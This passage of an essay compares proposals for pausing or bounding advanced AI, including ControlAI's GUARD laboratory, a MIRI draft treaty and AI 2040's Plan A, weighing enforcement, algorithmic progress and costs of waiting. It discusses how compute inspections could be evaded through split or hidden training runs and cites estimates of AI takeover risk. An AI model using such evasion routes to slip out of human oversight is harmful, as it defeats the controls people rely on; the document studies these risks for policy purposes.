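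A proof also depends on the checker being correct, though this is the easiest of the remaining problems. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug in which two ways of running the same text function gave different answers. The security firm used the disagreement to derive a contradiction, which let Lean prove anything, including Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. The proof also required an extra assumption that Lean lists on request, and independently written checkers reduce the danger further.

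A harder problem is that zlib and seL4 are programs whose code people can read and reason about, while a large language model is produced by training rather than written line by line. There is no comparable proof about the AI that proves zlib correct.

### Can AI automate most work and stay bounded?

Miotti expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour even during the 20 years without superintelligence. Yet he says the transformative AI he likens to AlphaFold would not be a generalist agent. It is hard to see how one system could fit both descriptions. Most jobs involve reading messages, dealing with people, using software and deciding what to do next, so an AI that could do most jobs would have to do all of these. Its developers could not limit it by leaving out chemistry, because some of the jobs are in chemistry. If many copies ran at high speed, the system might also cross the plan's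 threshold for superintelligence.

The best reply is that "AI" doesn't have to mean one system. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and fewer than one in fifty do now. Tractors, harvesters and milking machines each took over one part of the work. Thousands of bounded tools could likewise automate much of an economy, with a separate safety argument for each.

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, develops a version of this idea in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would still allow general tools built from parts that people can control.

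Combining safe parts can produce an unsafe system. A program that plans chemical syntheses and a program that makes purchases may each be harmless alone, but together they could order the ingredients for a poison. Engineers can sometimes prove that a combination is safe by showing that each part guarantees what the others assume, but only if someone can specify what the whole system must never do. They can do this for a power grid, but for an economy they would again have to define "serious harm".

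Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would remove an AI's agency but keep its breadth. The "Scientist AI" that he and his colleagues proposed in 2025 has no goals of its own and takes no actions. It forms theories that explain the data and answers questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It could also estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance were too high. These estimates would supply numbers for the formula for serious harm, but they would not be proofs.

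A Scientist AI fits Phase 2 awkwardly. If it knew far more than any human, it might count as superintelligence under the plan's definition, which depends on capability and not on whether a system acts. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out each answer. And if it only answers questions, people still have to do the rest of the work.

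Aguirre's approach is closer to what Miotti describes, and seems the more promising way to reconcile his two claims. But someone has to divide up the work, pass results from one tool to the next and notice when a job has gone wrong. If people do this, a good deal of the labour remains human, and if a general AI does it, it will need the breadth that the separate tools were meant to avoid.

Narrow tools may also do their own jobs less well than general models. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Docker imagined a system like AlphaFold that proves statements about software, and Miotti agreed that such a system could stay narrow. But the AI that verified zlib was a general-purpose model not specially trained to prove theorems, and Dalrymple cancelled ARIA's specialised work because he expected general models to catch up. Governments could ban general models and accept weaker tools, but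 they would then probably get less automation than Miotti promises.

AI development would have to remain largely human work in any case, because a system that automated it would break Phase 0's ban on AIs improving AIs.

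## Who would build transformative AI, and would the world wait for it?

Under ControlAI's plan, transformative AI would be built by GUARD, the joint laboratory from Phase 1. GUARD could do research forbidden to companies and would share whatever it proved safe with member states. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti compared it to CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together. GUARD's researchers would take on the riskiest work, some of which may also be the most useful, so they would work under the kind of security that governments use for military secrets.

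GUARD also gives countries a reason to sign the agreement. Docker asked why Nigeria should join an agreement that limits what it may build when it might grow faster outside. Miotti answered that Nigeria faces the same risk of extinction as everyone else, and that members would share whatever GUARD makes. The laboratory would also let rival governments pursue powerful AI together, so that none of them had to break the rules to get it.

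The International AI Safety Commission would police compliance. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and Miotti expects future chips to report whether a training run has a valid licence. A violator could split the run among many smaller sites, but the chips would then have to exchange data over the internet, which is slow. States that cheated would face sanctions. Miotti's precedents include the ban on human cloning and the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention is a weak precedent, since it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

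Members would also bear the burdens of joining before they got the benefits. Inspections start when a country joins, but GUARD has to prove a system safe before sharing it. Nobody can yet do that for a general-purpose model, so in the early years members would get only narrow tools. A government that expected to make its own advanced chips soon might decide it could do better alone.

### Who would get the results?

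Docker doubted that Nigeria would receive much, because an advance in AI can usually be used for harm as well as good. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem even after people had learned to control AI. GUARD might therefore release some results only to the governments of member states.

That does weaken the promise of broad benefit, though how much depends on the product. If GUARD built a system that could design both drugs and pathogens, a health ministry could run it in a secure facility and publish the drug designs, so patients would lose little. But a university chemist or a start-up in Lagos would have to ask a government for access, and some governments would rather use the system for weapons.

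Sharing the system with governments is risky too. Miotti himself argues that every extra actor with access to a dangerous technology adds to the risk. If 100 governments held such a system and each had a one in a thousand chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft over 20 years would be about 86 per cent. GUARD could avoid this by keeping the system and letting members send it questions, but then GUARD would decide whose questions to answer.

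Whoever runs the laboratory would hold great power. Miotti expects an AI that can automate much of the world's labour to bring its controllers enormous economic and military strength, and he wants a joint laboratory so that no single state controls it alone. He concedes that nobody has worked out how to distribute the wealth. People might use it to make everyone rich at once or to settle other planets, and he doesn't think more technology will answer such questions. He also wants societies to decide together what they will not automate, and thinks political leaders should stay human. He calls this the spirit of democracy, but he did not describe how the members would decide together when one of them, China, is not a democracy.

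An audience member at Wood's webinar asked who would choose the guardians. Wood posted the question on dw2 without an answer. A year later he argued there that the few people who control powerful AI deserve as much attention as the AI itself. They needn't be especially bad people, he wrote, but once they have that power, everyone else has lost their leverage. If he is right, members must agree on GUARD's sharing rules before it has anything valuable to share.

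### Vetoes and the Baruch Plan

Phase 1 would also have an executive board modelled on the UN Security Council. According to a passage that another of Wood's questioners quoted, major states and supranational organisations would be permanent members with vetoes, and a two-thirds majority of a wider council would elect the other members. A permanent member caught training a forbidden model could therefore block the board's response.

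The questioner compared this with the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs. The questioner blamed the veto for the failure of both the Baruch Plan and its Soviet rival, the Gromyko Plan.

Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of cheats. This helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, because the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. The Soviet Union also wanted America to disarm first.

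This supports Whitfield's idea of two successive treaties. He thinks governments could agree much sooner on a treaty that keeps the vetoes. With that in place, they could stand up to the big technology companies and negotiate a stronger treaty along Baruch's lines. The second treaty is the weak point, because the states with vetoes would have to give them up, and the five permanent members of the Security Council have kept theirs since 1945.

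### Could the wait last?

Even a well-run board could stop only what its inspectors could find. *A Path to Human Autonomy*, a LessWrong essay that discusses ControlAI's plan, argues that nobody can count on a delay of more than a handful of years. Inspectors can see the data centre needed to train a huge model, but researchers can look for better algorithms without one. The author expects laboratories to move their researchers to that search if governments stop the big training runs. Stopping the research too would mean monitoring personal computers everywhere, which the author considers infeasible. Even nationalising the leading laboratories might extend the delay by only two or three years.

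The faster algorithms improve, the sooner this defeats the inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

The LessWrong essay estimated that transformers, the design behind today's language models, had improved about 1,000-fold in seven years. A commenter thought the improvement was between 5-fold and 20-fold. The commenter argued that if the larger figure were right, somebody should have been able to match Meta's Llama 3 with 128 chips, six weeks and $300,000. Nobody had, and the author acknowledged that the 1,000-fold estimate might be wrong.

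The disagreement matters a great deal over 20 years. If a dangerous system takes *C* operations with today's methods, and algorithms improve by a factor *r* each year, then after *n* years it takes:

*C* / *rⁿ*

Nobody knows *C*. Suppose it is 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times Phase 0's threshold for a training licence. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training the system on all 16 would take this long:

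| Improvement in algorithms | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 10 months | 7 minutes |
| 20 times every seven years | About 700 years | 9.5 years |

This doesn't account for better chips, and neither trend is likely to hold for 20 years. But at the faster rate, somebody could build the system in secret halfway through the wait. At the slower rate, a small group would struggle to build it in secret even by the end.

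Phase 0 would slow progress on algorithms by stopping AIs from improving AIs, but Miotti wants to leave people free to improve them. Comparing models with remote workers, as he proposes, would identify an efficient new model only after somebody had built it. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban the research too. They think governments could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a rival plan from 2026, would instead restrict chip supply and let algorithms improve, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

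GUARD makes the problem worse, because its staff would be looking for the methods that nobody else should have. The Manhattan Project had tight security too, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb design to the Soviet Union. The Soviets then had to make plutonium, whereas someone who stole an algorithm from GUARD might need only a roomful of chips.

Wood is more hopeful that a pause could last. He expects narrow AI to improve monitoring at least as fast as developers improve training. He thinks fewer people will want to build unsafe superintelligence once they understand the danger, and more will report those who try. He also expects that once people can see how safer AI would bring abundance, they will keep the agreement out of anticipation rather than fear.

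Wood's point about monitoring is sound for data centres, but better software doesn't help inspectors examine a building they don't know about. Fear has not stopped development so far. The heads of leading AI companies have warned of catastrophe for years and kept building, and Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk joined in because he believed it would happen without him. A treaty that bound his rivals would remove that excuse, so fear, Wood's second reason, may work better after an agreement than before one. Abundance would help most, but it depends on GUARD or the makers of narrow AI delivering some of it early.

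### What would the wait cost?

Even if the world waits successfully, people will go on dying of diseases that stronger AI might have helped to cure. Another of Wood's questioners cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who wants faster progress in AI partly to deal with climate change. Wood replies to this kind of objection that narrow AI can make decisive contributions to such problems. AlphaFold has done so in biology. In mathematics and software, though, general models have overtaken many specialised ones, so narrow AI probably would not provide all the benefits of stronger AI.

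Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If general AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and narrow tools would take five years longer to do the same, waiting for the narrow tools would mean roughly 5 million more deaths. By comparison, lowering the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 8 million of the people now alive, on average. Waiting would also delay treatments for other diseases, so the full death toll would be higher, but anyone who puts the risk of extinction at several per cent should still accept a long wait if it removes most of that risk.

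Waiting may not remove the danger from AI, however. If the agreement collapsed after ten years and the race resumed, the patients who died during the wait would have died for very little. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) adds that other dangers AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue in the meantime. He thinks this is a reason to delay for decades at most.

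### When would other plans resume?

The MIRI draft sets no end date for its restrictions. Governments would lift them only when researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project would also have to be in place. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades and think five years might not be enough.

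Until then, they would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of ControlAI's licence threshold. Several 2025 models had already passed that level. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow ones for uses such as self-driving cars.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues gives up more than ControlAI's plan does. No GUARD would build transformative AI during the halt, so members would have less to gain from staying. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty gives up useful AI and America's lead, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse. They also think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

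*AI 2040* would wait a much shorter time. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it holds that people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. In its preferred scenario, Plan A, the United States and China track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of AI chips and let each other's auditors into their data centres. Existing companies then keep building under a shared capability limit, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as able as the best human experts. They use those AIs, confined to secure data centres, to work out how to align stronger ones, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

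The AI Futures Project chose this pace because it doubts that a longer halt would last. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. A cheat might also be able to use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips to build something decisive after a little more than a decade. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's judgment that even a well-run full halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". If that is right, GUARD would have half the time Miotti wants for the science and institutions behind Phase 2.

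Plan A gives up the protections that ControlAI considers indispensable. It relies on AIs to help design their successors, and it deliberately builds general systems that are close to superintelligence, or beyond it by ControlAI's definition. Instead of GUARD's secrecy, it would require companies to reveal their algorithms. Governments could then object to dangerous research, but anyone running a secret project could also read the algorithms.

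The deal could also leave the world worse off if it broke down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A race that restarted then would have about 10,000 times as much computing power. The AI Futures Project proposes putting China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them, so each owner would destroy its own machines if the deal failed. That might work, but it depends on two governments destroying their most valuable equipment during a crisis.

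A draft alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* covers a worse case, in which there is no treaty and a responsible company leads its rivals by a year at most. The company keeps building until its AIs can take over safety research, uses most of its lead to pause, and then lets the AIs manage further development. This plan requires much less of governments, but according to the roadmap, an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7 per cent with the most political will and 75 per cent with almost none.

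A treaty could also work without a general halt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits for models above a compute threshold, with a network of safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Countries would give up less, but they would rely on the institutes to recognise danger in time with current measuring tools.

Governments are far from adopting any of these plans. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Presidents Biden and Xi made a much narrower commitment in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set no limits on training and arranged no inspections. Under the MIRI draft, governments would therefore start with measures to build confidence and transparency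 with each other, and work up to the full agreement in stages.
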